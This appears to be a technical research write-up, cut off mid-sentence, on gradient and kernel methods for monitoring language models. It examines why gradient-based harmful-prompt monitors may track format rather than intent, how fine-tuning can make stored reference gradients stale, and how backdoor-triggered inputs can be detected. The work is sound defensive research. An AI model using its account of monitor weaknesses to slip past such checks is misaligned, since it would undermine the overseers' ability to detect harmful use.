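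### Labels for the next word

Lin chose eight parts of speech and collected 128 passages for each, 1,024 in all. Each passage is 64 tokens long, and both the next word in the story and the word Gemma predicts have the required part of speech. An automatic tagger supplied these labels and six finer ones, such as past tense and plural. All 14 labels describe the word Gemma predicts, not the passage before it.

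For each of the 18 layers, Lin computed the top 25 eigenvectors of the flattened kernel, using only the gradients of the feed-forward layer's output matrix. This gave 450 candidate directions. Lin then used a singular value decomposition to reduce each eigenvector to one score per passage.

### Lanczos iteration

The flattened kernel has 268 million rows, one for every combination of passage and vocabulary token. Lin first replaces it with a suitably weighted kernel of Gemma's 640 final activations, which has the same nonzero eigenvalues because the logits are a fixed matrix times those activations. This smaller kernel has 1,024 × 640 = 655,360 rows, and storing it would still take about 1.7 TB.

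Lanczos iteration avoids storing it, because it only needs products of the kernel K with single vectors:

1. Start with a random vector v of length 1.
2. Compute Kv as J(Jᵀv), without building K or J.
3. Subtract the parts of the result that lie along earlier vectors, rescale the rest to length 1, and repeat from step 2 with this new vector.
4. After m rounds, write down how K acts on these m vectors. This gives a small m × m matrix, whose eigenvectors show how to combine the m vectors into approximate eigenvectors of K.

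This works because each multiplication by K stretches a vector most along the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. If a vector has equal parts along two eigenvectors with eigenvalues 10 and 1, three multiplications make the ratio 1,000 to 1. Lin used 50 rounds to find 25 eigenvectors.

### Kernel directions against principal components

The baseline was the top 25 principal components of the activations at each layer, which are the directions along which the activations vary most. Lin split the passages at random into two halves. For each label, Lin used one half to pick the best direction and its sign, and the other half to compute the AUROC. The table shows half of the labels.

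| Label of the predicted word | AUROC, best kernel direction | AUROC, best principal component |
|---|---|---|
| Infinitive | 0.9995 | 0.983 |
| Noun | 0.994 | 0.964 |
| Past tense | 0.957 | 0.951 |
| Adverb | 0.838 | 0.789 |
| Plural | 0.799 | 0.718 |
| Determiner | 0.758 | 0.717 |
| Third person | 0.841 | 0.859 |

Kernel directions did better on 13 of the 14 labels and worse on third person. The average gain was 0.034. With about 64 test examples for each part of speech, an AUROC near 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.03, so many of the individual gaps could be noise. The overall pattern is more convincing, because kernel directions also did better on 14 of 14, 11 of 14 and 11 of 13 labels when Lin drew three new sets of passages.

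Testing the best of the 450 directions on the second half of the data guards against overfitting. If the scores were random, the best direction would score about 0.62 on the half used for picking and about 0.5 on the other. Computing the directions from the kernel requires no labels, but picking the one for nouns does.

The result does not show that kernel features are better than a trained activation probe, because the baseline also found its directions without labels. A probe can combine all 640 activations of a layer, whereas each feature in this test was a single principal component. In Drechsel and Herbold's comparison, activations worked better for detecting concepts.

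The choice of labels also favours the kernel, because its eigenvalues rank directions by their effect on the output, which is what the labels describe. Principal components rank directions by variance, much of which may not affect the next word. Looking at the word Gemma predicts is an easier way to tell whether it is about to produce a noun.

The two methods also started from different activations. The kernel of the feed-forward output matrix compares the hidden activations inside the feed-forward layer, weighted by how later blocks use them. The baseline used the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. Principal components of the hidden activations would have been a more comparable baseline.

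Lin's examples show how hard it is to say what a direction represents. In the 20 passages that score highest on an infinitive direction in layer 16, the next word is always a verb. But 15 of them end in "to", and the rest end in "didn't", "didn't even" or "can". The direction could encode the predicted word or the last word of the passage. Passages such as "she walked to", where the next word is probably "the", would help distinguish the two possibilities.

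### Shortcuts in a linear network

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not elsewhere. In Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photos, 95% of the waterbirds in the training set appear in front of water, so a network can do well by using the background. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) proves that shortcuts of this kind have large eigenvalues in linear networks.

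They assume that the inputs form clusters. Cluster k contains a share π_k of the data and has mean μ_k and variance σ_k² in every direction. The kernel of a very wide linear network is proportional to x·x′, so its eigenfunctions depend only on the average of xxᵀ over the data:

E[xxᵀ] = σ²I + Σ_k π_k μ_k μ_kᵀ, where σ² = Σ_k π_k σ_k².

If v is an eigenvector of the sum on the right with eigenvalue a, then x·v is an eigenfunction of the kernel with eigenvalue σ² + a. Large clusters contribute most to the sum, so the directions that point to them get the largest eigenvalues, and the network learns those directions first. In this simple case, the kernel's eigenvectors are the principal components of the inputs, computed without subtracting the mean.

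Lim and colleagues also work out what remains after training with squared error. If the cluster means are perpendicular, the trained network gives the direction of cluster k a weight of size

π_k‖μ_k‖ / (σ² + π_k‖μ_k‖²).

Suppose the shortcut works in a cluster with 95% of the data and fails in one with the other 5%, and both cluster means have length 1. With σ² = 0.5, the eigenvalues are 1.45 and 0.55, and the weights are 0.66 and 0.09. With σ² = 0.001, the weights are 0.999 and 0.98, so the imbalance almost disappears. The shortcut therefore dominates the trained network only if the data vary enough within clusters. This second result describes the best linear function for the data, so it doesn't require a constant kernel.

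For real networks the evidence is experimental. Lim and colleagues measure the "availability" of a list of labels g as

gᵀKg / (‖g‖² ‖K‖),

where ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of K's squared entries. The value is high if the labels lie along the top eigenvectors. In a pretrained ResNet-18, shortcut labels had higher availability than the true labels on both Waterbirds and CelebA, a set of celebrity photos where the task was to recognize blond hair. However, Lim and colleagues chose the shortcut labels by checking which labels the network's predictions followed, and a trained network's kernel tends to align with its predictions anyway. A smaller experiment avoids this problem. They placed a patch in the corner of handwritten digits, and its availability rose as they enlarged it from 1 × 1 to 7 × 7 pixels.

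They also warn that an eigenvalue is an imperfect guide to a feature's influence on the trained network. In the formulas above, lengthening the mean always raises the eigenvalue, but beyond a certain length it lowers the weight.

### Robust and non-robust features in image kernels

Four years earlier, Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, had used kernel eigenvectors to study adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to fool a classifier. They split the prediction of an infinitely wide network into one part for each eigenvector:

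f⁽ⁱ⁾(x) = (1/λᵢ) k(x)ᵀψᵢ (ψᵢᵀy),

where k(x) again lists the kernel values between x and the training inputs. They then tested each part as a classifier in its own right, on normal images and on slightly altered ones.

On handwritten digits and on photos of cars and planes, the parts with the largest eigenvalues tended to be robust, meaning that they still predicted the label on the altered images. One seemed to follow an image's dominant colour and another its horizontal edges. Tsilivis and Kempe also found parts with smaller eigenvalues that predicted the label well on normal images but failed on altered ones, and that looked like noise to people. Keeping only the robust parts did not produce a classifier that was both accurate and robust, so the parts with smaller eigenvalues carried information needed for classification.

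Robust features can still be shortcuts. A watery background would probably count as robust, because a tiny change to the pixels doesn't remove it.

### What this implies for harmful prompts

If the weights move a small distance t along the direction that corresponds to a kernel eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, the squared changes in the outputs over the dataset add up to about λt². The outputs on that dataset are therefore most sensitive to weight changes along the directions with the largest eigenvalues, but these directions need not correspond to what a monitor is meant to detect.

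For a single output, the kernel is a sum over its eigenvectors:

K(x, x′) = Σ_k λ_k ψ_k(x) ψ_k(x′).

Suppose one eigenvector tracks the format of a prompt, with eigenvalue 100, and another tracks harmful intent, with eigenvalue 1. Every prompt scores +1 or −1 on each, up to a common scale factor. A harmful and a harmless prompt in the same format then have a similarity of 100 − 1 = 99, while two harmful prompts in different formats have a similarity of −100 + 1 = −99. Unweighted gradient similarity would therefore group these prompts almost entirely by format. A trained classifier could still use the intent direction by giving it a large weight, and reweighting the gradients by inverse curvature would have a similar effect.

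The claim that harmful intent has a small eigenvalue in language models is an inference, because the experiments above did not use harmful prompts. GradSafe's results loosely fit this inference, since the method did worse with a single cosine over the whole gradient. But that version still did far better than guessing, so the unweighted gradient contains some information about harm.

### Format and content in measured gradients

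The closest measurements come from research on choosing training data. *LESS* (2024) selects training examples whose gradients resemble those of a target task. The paper includes cases where gradients capture the essence of a task and word overlap does not. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) tested this interpretation in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* by varying task and format separately. They rewrote the questions of five benchmarks for seven answer formats, such as True/False, multiple choice with four lettered options, or structured data, and computed the gradients of the answers.

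Across eight models, the cosine between different benchmarks with the same kind of answer was about 0.4, after correcting for noise within each dataset. It was about 0 when the benchmark was the same but the kinds of answer differed. Kim and colleagues also checked the data that *LESS* had selected for a multiple-choice test, and found that single-letter answers were 3.7 times as common as in the original pool.

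When a monitor uses the same reply for every prompt, the format of the answer can't distinguish one prompt from another. The format adds to the part that all gradients share, as does any standard instruction placed before the prompt. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) notes that shared templates often produce large gradient components, and reduces the weight of roughly the top 1,000 of 65,536 components. The experiment by Kim and colleagues does not show how much of the remaining gradient reflects a prompt's own format or topic.

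Holding the format constant seems to make content easier to detect. In *How Output Format Confounds Data Quality and Capability in Instruction Tuning*, Gan, Wei and colleagues (2026) wrote the answers to 12 tasks in four formats. They subtracted each dataset's average gradient direction over the formats and compared what was left, format by format. This matched all 48 datasets with unshuffled answers to the right task. Shuffling the answers barely lowered the similarity to the right task, from 0.978 to 0.971, whereas changing only the format lowered it to 0.365. The gradients therefore identified the task well but gave almost no indication of whether the answers were right. If prompts behave similarly, topic will be easier to recognize than intent.

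*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) tests gradient methods on cases where the answer is known. The researchers trained small language models with and without the sentences that contain a grammatical construction or support a fact, then used gradients to look for those sentences. Of the three methods they compared, unweighted gradient similarity was consistently the weakest. The other two correct for curvature, but this did not remove word matching. With one of them, 66% of the ten top-ranked sentences for each Wikipedia fact, on average, mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, and 19% mentioned both.

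Another remedy is to take the gradient of a different output. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) replaces the loss on a test example with the activation of a direction that represents a concept, such as "evil". On four datasets that make a model misbehave, removing the examples this method ranked highest worked better than removing those chosen by the loss gradient. A prompt monitor could similarly differentiate the output of a harm probe instead of the probability of "Sure", but it would then also need the probe.

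### Does harm lie in a large or a small direction?

*What is in Your Safe Data?* (2024) ranks harmless training examples by how closely their gradients match those of ten examples of hate speech. Of the top 100 from Alpaca, a set of instructions with answers, 32 were maths or unit-conversion questions. The matches were meaningful, because fine-tuning on maths examples weakened a model's safety training more than fine-tuning on random ones. Gradient similarity compares the effects of training on two examples, and training on a unit conversion can have some of the same effects as training on hate speech, even if its writer meant no harm.

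Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* that safe behaviour depends on a few directions in weight space with high Fisher information, which is a reason to expect large eigenvalues rather than small ones. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) also uses Fisher information to define a safety-relevant subspace, which it estimates from harmful prompts paired with refusals. But both papers use only safety data to find these directions. A direction that controls the first word of every reply could have high Fisher information on both harmful prompts and requests for cake recipes, in which case it would not help tell them apart.

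A researcher could settle the question more directly with Lim and colleagues' availability measure. They could pair each of the closely matched safe and unsafe prompts in XSTest with "Sure", compute the kernel, and compare the availability of the harm labels with that of topic and wording labels.

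## How far the kernel moves in image networks and in fine-tuned language models

An operator who sets up a gradient monitor stores something computed from the model at one moment: a reference gradient, a selection of slices or the weights of a classifier. Developers then keep training the model, and the stored data may stop working if the gradients change too much. Most measurements of this change compare two kernels over the same inputs, using the cosine

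cos(K, K′) = Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼK′ᵢⱼ / (‖K‖ ‖K′‖),

where ‖K‖ is again the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Multiplying a kernel by a constant does not affect the cosine. Kernel matrices have no negative eigenvalues, so it always lies between 0 and 1.

### Image networks trained from scratch

In *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) trained ResNet20, a small convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for 200 epochs. They measured how fast the kernel changed by comparing kernels 0.4 epochs apart. It changed very quickly for the first two or three epochs, then at a slow, nearly constant speed. Lowering the learning rate during training, as is usual, would also slow the kernel, but a run with a constant learning rate showed the same pattern. The speed never reached zero, so small changes can still add up over a long run.

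They also tested how useful the kernel was at different points in training. They trained the network normally up to some epoch, replaced it with its first-order approximation in the weights, and continued training that approximation, whose kernel cannot change. The kernel from epoch 3 or 4 led to at most a third as many errors as the initial kernel. Kernels from between epochs 30 and 90 matched full training. Much of the kernel's improvement therefore happens within a few epochs, but it keeps improving for the first 15% to 45% of the run.

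In another experiment, Fort and colleagues copied a partly trained network and trained the copies on the same data in different random orders. When they copied the network in the first few epochs, the copies' kernels ended up differing more from each other than when they copied it later. Two models trained from the same checkpoint may therefore need separate reference gradients.

In *Implicit Regularization via Neural Feature Alignment*, Baratin, George and colleagues (2020) studied the direction in which the kernel changes. They trained VGG19, a larger convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 and computed its kernel over 100 images and 10 outputs, giving 1,000 eigenvalues. By the time the network fitted every training label, the average eigenvalue had grown more than a hundredfold. The largest eigenvalues grew fastest, and the top 40 ended up making up over 70% of their sum across all 1,000. The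 kernel also became more closely aligned with the class labels. In a toy task where the label depended on whether a point lay inside a disk, the leading eigenvectors came to trace the disk's boundary.

So training concentrates the kernel on whatever the network is learning to predict. A property that doesn't help with the training task could lose its share of the kernel even if the network still represents it. The degree of concentration also depends on the learning rate. When Baratin and colleagues lowered it from 0.01 to 0.003, the kernel still became concentrated early in training, but its effective number of directions stayed about three times as high.

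Under special conditions, the kernel can take its final shape before the network's outputs have changed much. Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners*, call this silent alignment. Their simplest case is a two-layer linear network f(x) = a·(Wx), whose kernel is

K(x, x′) = (Wx)·(Wx′) + |a|² x·x′.

Suppose the targets are proportional to β·x, where β has length 1. If the weights start out tiny, early training soon makes each row of W a multiple of β, so that W ≈ aβᵀ. Substituting this gives

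K(x, x′) ≈ |a|² [(β·x)(β·x′) + x·x′].

The kernel now gives twice as much weight to the direction β as to any other direction. From then on, only the length of a grows, so the kernel gets larger but keeps its shape while the loss falls. The gradient of the output is a(β·x) with respect to a and axᵀ with respect to W, so its direction also stays the same. A reference gradient stored at this stage would therefore keep the correct direction, but not the correct length.

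Atanasov and colleagues found the same pattern in a nonlinear network trained on 1,000 images of the digits 0 and 1. They tracked the kernel's alignment with the labels, using the formula that Lim and colleagues later used for the availability of shortcuts. Alignment settled at about time 50 in their units, but the loss and the size of the kernel only began to change at about 300. The effect depends on small initial weights and on whitened data (data transformed to vary equally in all directions). On other data, the kernel's eigenvectors have to keep changing while the loss falls. Fine-tuning a language model meets neither condition, so the result gives no reason to expect stable gradients there.

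More recently, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric Teaching of Attention Learners*, trained a vision transformer for 800 epochs on images with depth and segmentation maps and tracked its kernel on ten fixed training points. The kernel's distance from the limiting kernel in their theory fell sharply within 50 epochs and stayed near zero. In their plots, the kernel looks almost the same from epoch 219 to the end.

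The learning rate rose for 40 epochs and then followed a cosine decay, so at epoch 219 it was still about 87% of its peak. The decay therefore can't explain why the kernel settled so early, though it may have helped keep the kernel in place later. The measurement is also coarse, because ten points give only 55 distinct entries and a colour plot hides changes that are small compared with the largest entry. Such a plot could miss a slow drift like the one in ResNet20.

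### When fine-tuning behaves like kernel regression

Fine-tuning starts from weights that already work well, so it may change the kernel less than training from scratch. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, wanted to know why fine-tuning more than 100 million weights on a couple of dozen examples doesn't cause severe overfitting. They say that training shows kernel behaviour if it meets two conditions:

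- Linearization: each training step changes the output by about the amount that the gradient predicts.
- Fixed features: for any given input, the gradient of the output stays about the same as before training, or ∇f(x; θₜ) ≈ ∇f(x; θ₀), where θ₀ is the list of starting weights and θₜ the list after t steps.

A stored reference requires fixed features, at least for the Jacobian. This condition is stricter than a constant kernel because the gradients themselves must stay fixed, not only their inner products.

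Malladi and colleagues studied masked language models, which learn to fill in missing words. To classify a review, they add a phrase such as "This is" followed by a blank, and compare the model's logits for "great" and "terrible". A good pretrained model can nearly classify reviews this way before fine-tuning, so its output errors start small and its weights barely need to move. Malladi and colleagues prove that fine-tuning with such a prompt can produce kernel behaviour in the limit of infinite width, assuming that the pretrained model solves the task perfectly in that limit. The proof does not cover fine-tuning with a new, randomly initialized output layer, because the errors then start large.

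Their experiments on 14 language tasks support this account. Kernel regression with the initial eNTK worked well only with a meaningful prompt, and where it worked, the kernel often described the course of training. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) point out in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* that it did not always do so.

Developers mostly train language models with Adam, which rescales the step for each weight. Early in training, Adam moves every weight by about the same amount whatever the size of its gradient, so the ordinary kernel doesn't predict how training on x′ affects x. Malladi and colleagues show that the right similarity measure for this stage is ∇f(x)·sign(∇f(x′)). They also cite a result that no kernel can describe the later stages of large-batch training with Adam.

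The theory is therefore most reassuring when the model's output errors are small at the start of fine-tuning. Teaching a model to refuse requests it currently answers, or to answer ones it refuses, starts with large errors, so the proof doesn't cover it. This is the kind of training that matters most for monitoring harmful prompts. The kernel might still be fairly stable in practice, as it was in Lu and colleagues' safety training.

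### Penalizing distance from the starting weights

Rahimi Afzal and colleagues try to bring about kernel behaviour by adding a penalty to the training loss:

(λ/2) ‖θ − θ₀‖².

For squared error and gradient descent, they prove that the distance from the starting weights after time t is at most

C (1 − e^(−λt)) / λ,

where C depends on the initial error and on how sensitive the outputs are to the weights. Without a penalty, this bound grows in proportion to t. With one, it never exceeds C/λ. From this they derive a bound on the gap between the fine-tuned network and its linear approximation.

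They tested the method on RoBERTa-base, a masked language model with 125 million weights. They fine-tuned it with cross-entropy loss, a variant of Adam, and LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and adds a product of two thin trainable matrices, BA, to each chosen weight matrix. The tasks were to classify whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA) and whether a film review is positive (SST-2). In the table, the gap is the size of the difference between the outputs of the fine-tuned and linear models.

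| Penalty λ | CoLA: distance | CoLA: gap | CoLA: accuracy | SST-2: distance | SST-2: gap | SST-2: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.960 | 1.47 | 79.7% | 2.519 | 2.791 | 91.6% |
| 0.1 | 0.822 | 1.28 | 80.2% | 1.589 | 3.397 | 92.4% |
| 1 | 0.615 | 1.27 | 80.2% | 0.520 | 3.217 | 92.8% |
| 10 | 0.350 | 1.12 | 79.6% | 0.336 | 2.303 | 91.2% |
| 50 | 0.280 | 1.06 | 74.6% | 0.292 | 1.712 | 89.3% |

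A strong enough penalty brought both models modestly closer to linear. Setting λ to 10 reduced the gap by 24% on CoLA and 17% on SST-2. A weak penalty widened the gap on SST-2, even though the weights moved much less.

The remaining gap is also large in absolute terms. Without a penalty, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the fine-tuned and linear models' predictions on SST-2 was 0.54, and with λ = 10 it was still 0.43. A divergence of 0.54 occurs, for example, when the fine-tuned model gives a label a probability of 99% and the linear model gives it 55%. For RoBERTa with LoRA, the linear approximation therefore fails to reproduce the fine-tuned model's predictions, even though the weights stay close to their starting values.

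The penalty could still help with monitoring by keeping reference gradients valid for longer, though Rahimi Afzal and colleagues didn't test that use. If the Jacobian changes by at most L for each unit of distance in weight space, a stored Jacobian is off by at most L times the distance the weights have moved. Setting λ to 10 reduced that distance by 64% on CoLA and 87% on SST-2, and accuracy hardly changed.

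### Kernel cosines in larger language models

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured the kernel in models with up to 8 billion parameters in *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation*. Their method selects general training examples to help a model in a specialized field, such as law or medicine. It computes the kernel only once, before fine-tuning, so they checked whether fine-tuning changes it.

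They fine-tuned Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B with LoRA on financial, medical, legal and psychological tasks, three times each. After ten epochs, the average cosine with the initial kernel was above 0.99 in every case except one. On the financial task, they also tested two more models and two other ways of fine-tuning: IA3, which trains only a small set of scaling factors, and full fine-tuning of all weights. The cosines after ten epochs were:

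| Model | LoRA | IA3 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 0.9991 | 0.9988 | 0.9961 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.9975 | 1.0000 | 0.9853 |
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 0.9989 | 0.9999 | 0.9979 |
| Hermes3-8B | 0.9915 | 0.9992 | 0.9883 |

Full fine-tuning changed the kernel most in all four models. The exception among the LoRA runs was Qwen on medical questions, where the average cosine fell to 0.979 in the tenth epoch and the three runs differed widely. Llama's cosine on the financial task averaged 0.979 after one epoch and returned to 0.999 after two. A kernel can therefore change and then return close to its earlier state, so comparing only the first and last checkpoints can miss a period when the stored gradients fit poorly.

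In another test with Llama, the cosine stayed above 0.997 for 50 epochs at learning rates of 0.0002 and 0.002. At 0.02, training diverged and the kernel had no usable values. Wang and colleagues say the kernel is stable because fine-tuning with a moderate learning rate changes the pretrained weights only slightly.

To avoid computing a full Jacobian, they approximate the kernel by summing the model's outputs and taking the gradient of that sum with respect to the LoRA weights only. They justify this by showing that the gradients of different outputs are nearly perpendicular, and that the approximate kernel ranks pairs of inputs much as the standard kernel does, with rank correlations above 0.95.

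For a prompt monitor, though, summing the outputs may discard the information it needs. If the outputs are logits, the gradient of their sum measures how the weights raise or lower all of them together, and such a shift doesn't change the softmax probabilities. If the outputs are probabilities, they always sum to 1, so the gradient of their sum is zero. The entries of a monitor's output error p − y sum to zero, so the loss gradient depends only on differences between logits. A stable kernel for the sum therefore does not guarantee that the gradient of the "Sure" logit relative to the "Sorry" logit is equally stable.

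### Why a cosine near 1 is weak evidence

The cosine mostly reflects the largest eigenvalues. Take these two kernels over three inputs:

K = diag(100, 2, 1) and K′ = diag(100, 1, 2).

The entrywise products of K and K′ sum to 10,004, and each kernel has a squared norm of 10,005, so their cosine is 0.9999 even though the second and third eigenvectors have swapped places. A monitor that used the second eigenvector of K to detect harmful prompts would measure something else if it used the second eigenvector of K′.

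Large shared components have the same effect. Suppose an operator has 100 prompts, half of them harmful. Before fine-tuning, two prompts have a similarity of 1.1 if they are both harmful or both harmless, and 0.9 otherwise. After fine-tuning, the similarity is 1.1 if the prompts have the same format and 0.9 if they don't, and format is unrelated to harm. The kernel no longer contains any information about harm, but the cosine between the kernels before and after fine-tuning is 0.990. Subtracting the average gradient from each prompt's gradient before computing the kernels would reveal the change, because the cosine would then be 0.

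The more uneven a kernel's eigenvalues are, the more the kernel can change without much effect on the cosine. In the VGG19 network, the top 40 eigenvalues made up at least 70% of the total. If the eigenvalues were equal within the top 40 and equal within the other 960, the 960 would contribute less than 1% of the kernel's squared norm. Replacing their part of the kernel with an unrelated one of the same size would leave the cosine above 0.99.

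The Davis–Kahan theorem, a standard result about matrices, gives a better criterion. An eigenvector is stable when the kernel's change is small compared with the gap between its eigenvalue and the nearest other one. In the three-input example, the change has size 1. The first eigenvector can hardly turn because its gap is 98. The second turns completely, which the theorem allows because its gap is only 1.

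The theorem also applies to groups of eigenvectors, with the gap measured between the group's eigenvalues and the rest. This is why the blocks of eigenvectors in Lin's modular-addition network were more stable than the individual vectors inside them. A classifier that can combine all the eigenvectors in a block should therefore keep working longer than one that relies on a single eigenvector.

A cosine c can be converted into a size for use with the theorem. After the best rescaling, the part of the new kernel that doesn't match the old one has a relative size of √(1 − c²):

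- At 0.9991, the figure for Llama with LoRA, the mismatch is 4% of the kernel's norm.
- At 0.99, it is 14%.
- At 0.9853, the figure for Qwen with full fine-tuning, it is 17%.

If one direction dominated the kernel, its leading eigenvector would stay nearly the same under any of these changes. But if the eigenvector for harmful intent had an eigenvalue of only 1% of the kernel's norm, even the smallest of these changes could replace it. Wang and colleagues derive a similar limit. If the cosine stays above 1 − ε, training follows the initial kernel up to an error proportional to √(2ε)/(1 − ε), which is 14% for a cosine of 0.99. That may be acceptable for their purpose, choosing training data by average similarity, but a detector may depend on a much smaller part of the kernel.

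An operator could check stability more directly by computing the kernel on labelled harmful and harmless prompts with similar wording. After centring the kernel, the operator could measure how much the eigenvectors or classifier scores that the monitor uses have changed.

### Stored gradients can go stale while the kernel stays the same

Even a kernel that does not change at all is not enough for a stored reference gradient. Let R be any rotation of weight space, so that RRᵀ is the identity matrix. Replacing the Jacobian J by JR gives

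(JR)(JR)ᵀ = J RRᵀ Jᵀ = JJᵀ = K.

The kernel can stay the same while every gradient changes direction. For example, suppose a model with two weights has the Jacobian row (1, 0) for prompt A and (0, 1) for prompt B. Rotating both rows a quarter turn clockwise gives (0, −1) and (1, 0), and the kernel is the identity matrix before and after. If the operator stored (1, 0) as the reference for A, the similarity to that reference is now 0 for A and 1 for B, so the monitor misidentifies B as A.

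LoRA provides a realistic example. The model depends on the two trainable matrices, B and A, only through their product BA. Replacing them with BR and RᵀA, for any rotation R of the right size, leaves this product unchanged. The model's outputs and the kernel of the LoRA weights therefore stay the same, but the gradients with respect to those weights rotate. Training doesn't necessarily move the weights along such a rotation. However, two fine-tuning runs that start from different random adapters have no common coordinates, so an operator should not use one run's LoRA gradients as references for the other.

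The two definitions of stability differ in practice when the features rotate. Malladi and colleagues require fixed features, which rules out a rotation, but the cosine that Wang and colleagues measure allows one because it depends only on the kernel, which a rotation leaves unchanged.

Changes in the output error can also make references stale. Most monitors store the gradient of a loss, g = Jᵀe, and training is meant to change the predictions in e, even in the kernel regime. Suppose fine-tuning stops a model from refusing a harmful prompt, so that its reply probabilities change from those of the harmful prompt in the earlier three-token example to those of the safe one. If the Jacobian stays fixed and the kernel is the identity matrix, the prompt's old and new gradients have the same lengths, and the same angle between them, as the two output errors in that example. With "Sure" as the fixed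 reply, the gradient gets much shorter but hardly turns, while with "Sorry" it turns much more. A monitor that uses cosines and an affirmative reply would therefore be less affected by this change than one that uses dot products or a refusing reply.

Recomputing the reference gradients on the updated model removes both problems, because the stored and new gradients then come from the same weights and the same predictions. This takes four backward passes for GradSafe's references, but the operator should also reselect the slices and check the threshold, since both came from the old gradients. GradSafe-Adapt would need a new logistic regression and new gradients for its about 5,000 training prompts. Recomputation can't help if the updated kernel no longer separates harmful prompts from harmless ones.

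Activation probes can also become outdated. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that a concept's direction in activation space can drift when developers train a model against a probe. The original probe stays largely reliable if no gradient flows through its score, and refitting a linear probe recovered the concept in most of the settings tested.

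The fine-tuning studies above measured kernels, outputs and accuracy on the training task, but not the performance of a gradient monitor. To test this directly, one could fine-tune GradSafe's model and measure the detector's AUROC at several checkpoints, once with the original references and once with recomputed ones. The difference between the two scores at each checkpoint would show how much AUROC was lost by using outdated references. Any drop that remained after recomputation would come from changes in the model itself.

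## Finding backdoor inputs with gradients weighted by inverse curvature

A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker trains into a model and that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular tag in the prompt. Backdoors are convenient for testing a monitor because the experimenter knows which inputs it should flag. They are also a test case for mechanistic anomaly detection, which aims to flag outputs that come from an unusual process inside the model, even if the outputs look normal.

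*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) detects triggered inputs by comparing how the losses on different inputs respond to small changes in the weights. To a first approximation, this compares the inputs' gradients after shrinking their components along the directions to which the eNTK gives most weight.

### How functional attribution works

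The method derives from influence functions, which statisticians use to estimate how a fitted model would change if one training example counted slightly more. Suppose a model's weights minimize the total training loss, and let H be the Hessian of that loss, the matrix of second derivatives that measures its curvature. Increasing the importance of example i by a small amount ε moves the minimum by about −εH⁻¹gᵢ, where gᵢ is the example's gradient. The loss on another input j then changes by about

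−ε gⱼᵀH⁻¹gᵢ.

One step of gradient descent on example i would instead change the loss on example j by −η gⱼ·gᵢ. The factor H⁻¹ appears because the loss on all the other examples limits the change, most strongly in directions where a small step raises that loss a lot.

For a deep network, H is too large to invert and usually has no inverse at all. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, replace the inversion with random sampling. Lyons Keenan and colleagues adapt this to inputs that arrive after training:

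1. Collect inputs that the model handles normally, and split them into a sampling set and a reference set.
2. Starting from the trained weights, take many small, partly random steps that keep the loss on the sampling set low and stay near the starting point.
3. After every step, record the loss on each reference input and on the test input, using the model's own original output as the target.
4. Correlate the test input's list of losses with that of each reference input, and average the correlations. A low average suggests an anomaly.

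If two photos of aeroplanes both depend on weights that detect wings, disturbing those weights raises the loss on both. A photo that the model classifies as an aeroplane only because of a checkerboard trigger depends on other weights, so its loss changes separately from theirs. Unlike GradSafe, this method can score a prompt only after the model has responded to it.

*The Loss Kernel* (Adam, Furman and Hoogland, 2025) tested the idea on a small transformer that had learned both addition and division modulo 97. The covariance between the losses on two inputs was close to zero when the inputs came from different tasks and much larger when they came from the same task. But this was an easy case, because each task had its own input vocabulary and therefore its own input weights.

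### Where the inverse curvature comes from

Write δ for the random change in the weights. The sampler aims to draw δ with a probability proportional to

exp(−βL(w* + δ) − ½γ‖δ‖²),

where w* is the list of trained weights and L is the loss on the trusted data. The constant β sets how strongly the sampler avoids raising that loss, and γ sets how closely it stays to w*. Near a minimum, L rises by about ½δᵀHδ, so the exponent becomes −½δᵀ(βH + γI)δ, apart from a constant. This describes a normal distribution with covariance

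Σ = (βH + γI)⁻¹.

For small δ, the losses on two inputs change by about g·δ and g′·δ. Their covariance is therefore

gᵀ E[δδᵀ] g′ = gᵀΣg′.

Dividing by the two standard deviations gives the correlation, which is a cosine between gradients weighted by Σ. Kreer and colleagues also derive the next term, which compares the curvatures of the two losses. Lyons Keenan and colleagues acknowledge that the derivation is not strictly valid for neural networks, because it treats the loss as quadratic, and in many directions a real network's loss is not.

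If a model has two weights, the trusted loss has curvature 100 along the first and 1 along the second, and β = γ = 1, then Σ = diag(1/101, 1/2). The table compares a normal and an anomalous gradient with the trusted gradient (10, 1).

| Gradient | Plain cosine | Weighted product gᵀΣg′ | Weighted cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, (9, 1) | 1.00 | 90/101 + 1/2 = 1.39 | 1.00 |
| Anomalous, (9, −1) | 0.98 | 90/101 − 1/2 = 0.39 | 0.28 |

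The anomalous gradient differs from the trusted one mainly in the second entry, which is too small to affect the plain cosine much. Weighting is equivalent to dividing the first entry by √101 and the second by √2. The trusted gradient becomes (1.00, 0.71) and the anomalous one (0.90, −0.71), so the difference in the second entry now lowers the cosine substantially.

### How H relates to the Fisher matrix and the eNTK

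For cross-entropy loss, the Hessian is a sum of two parts:

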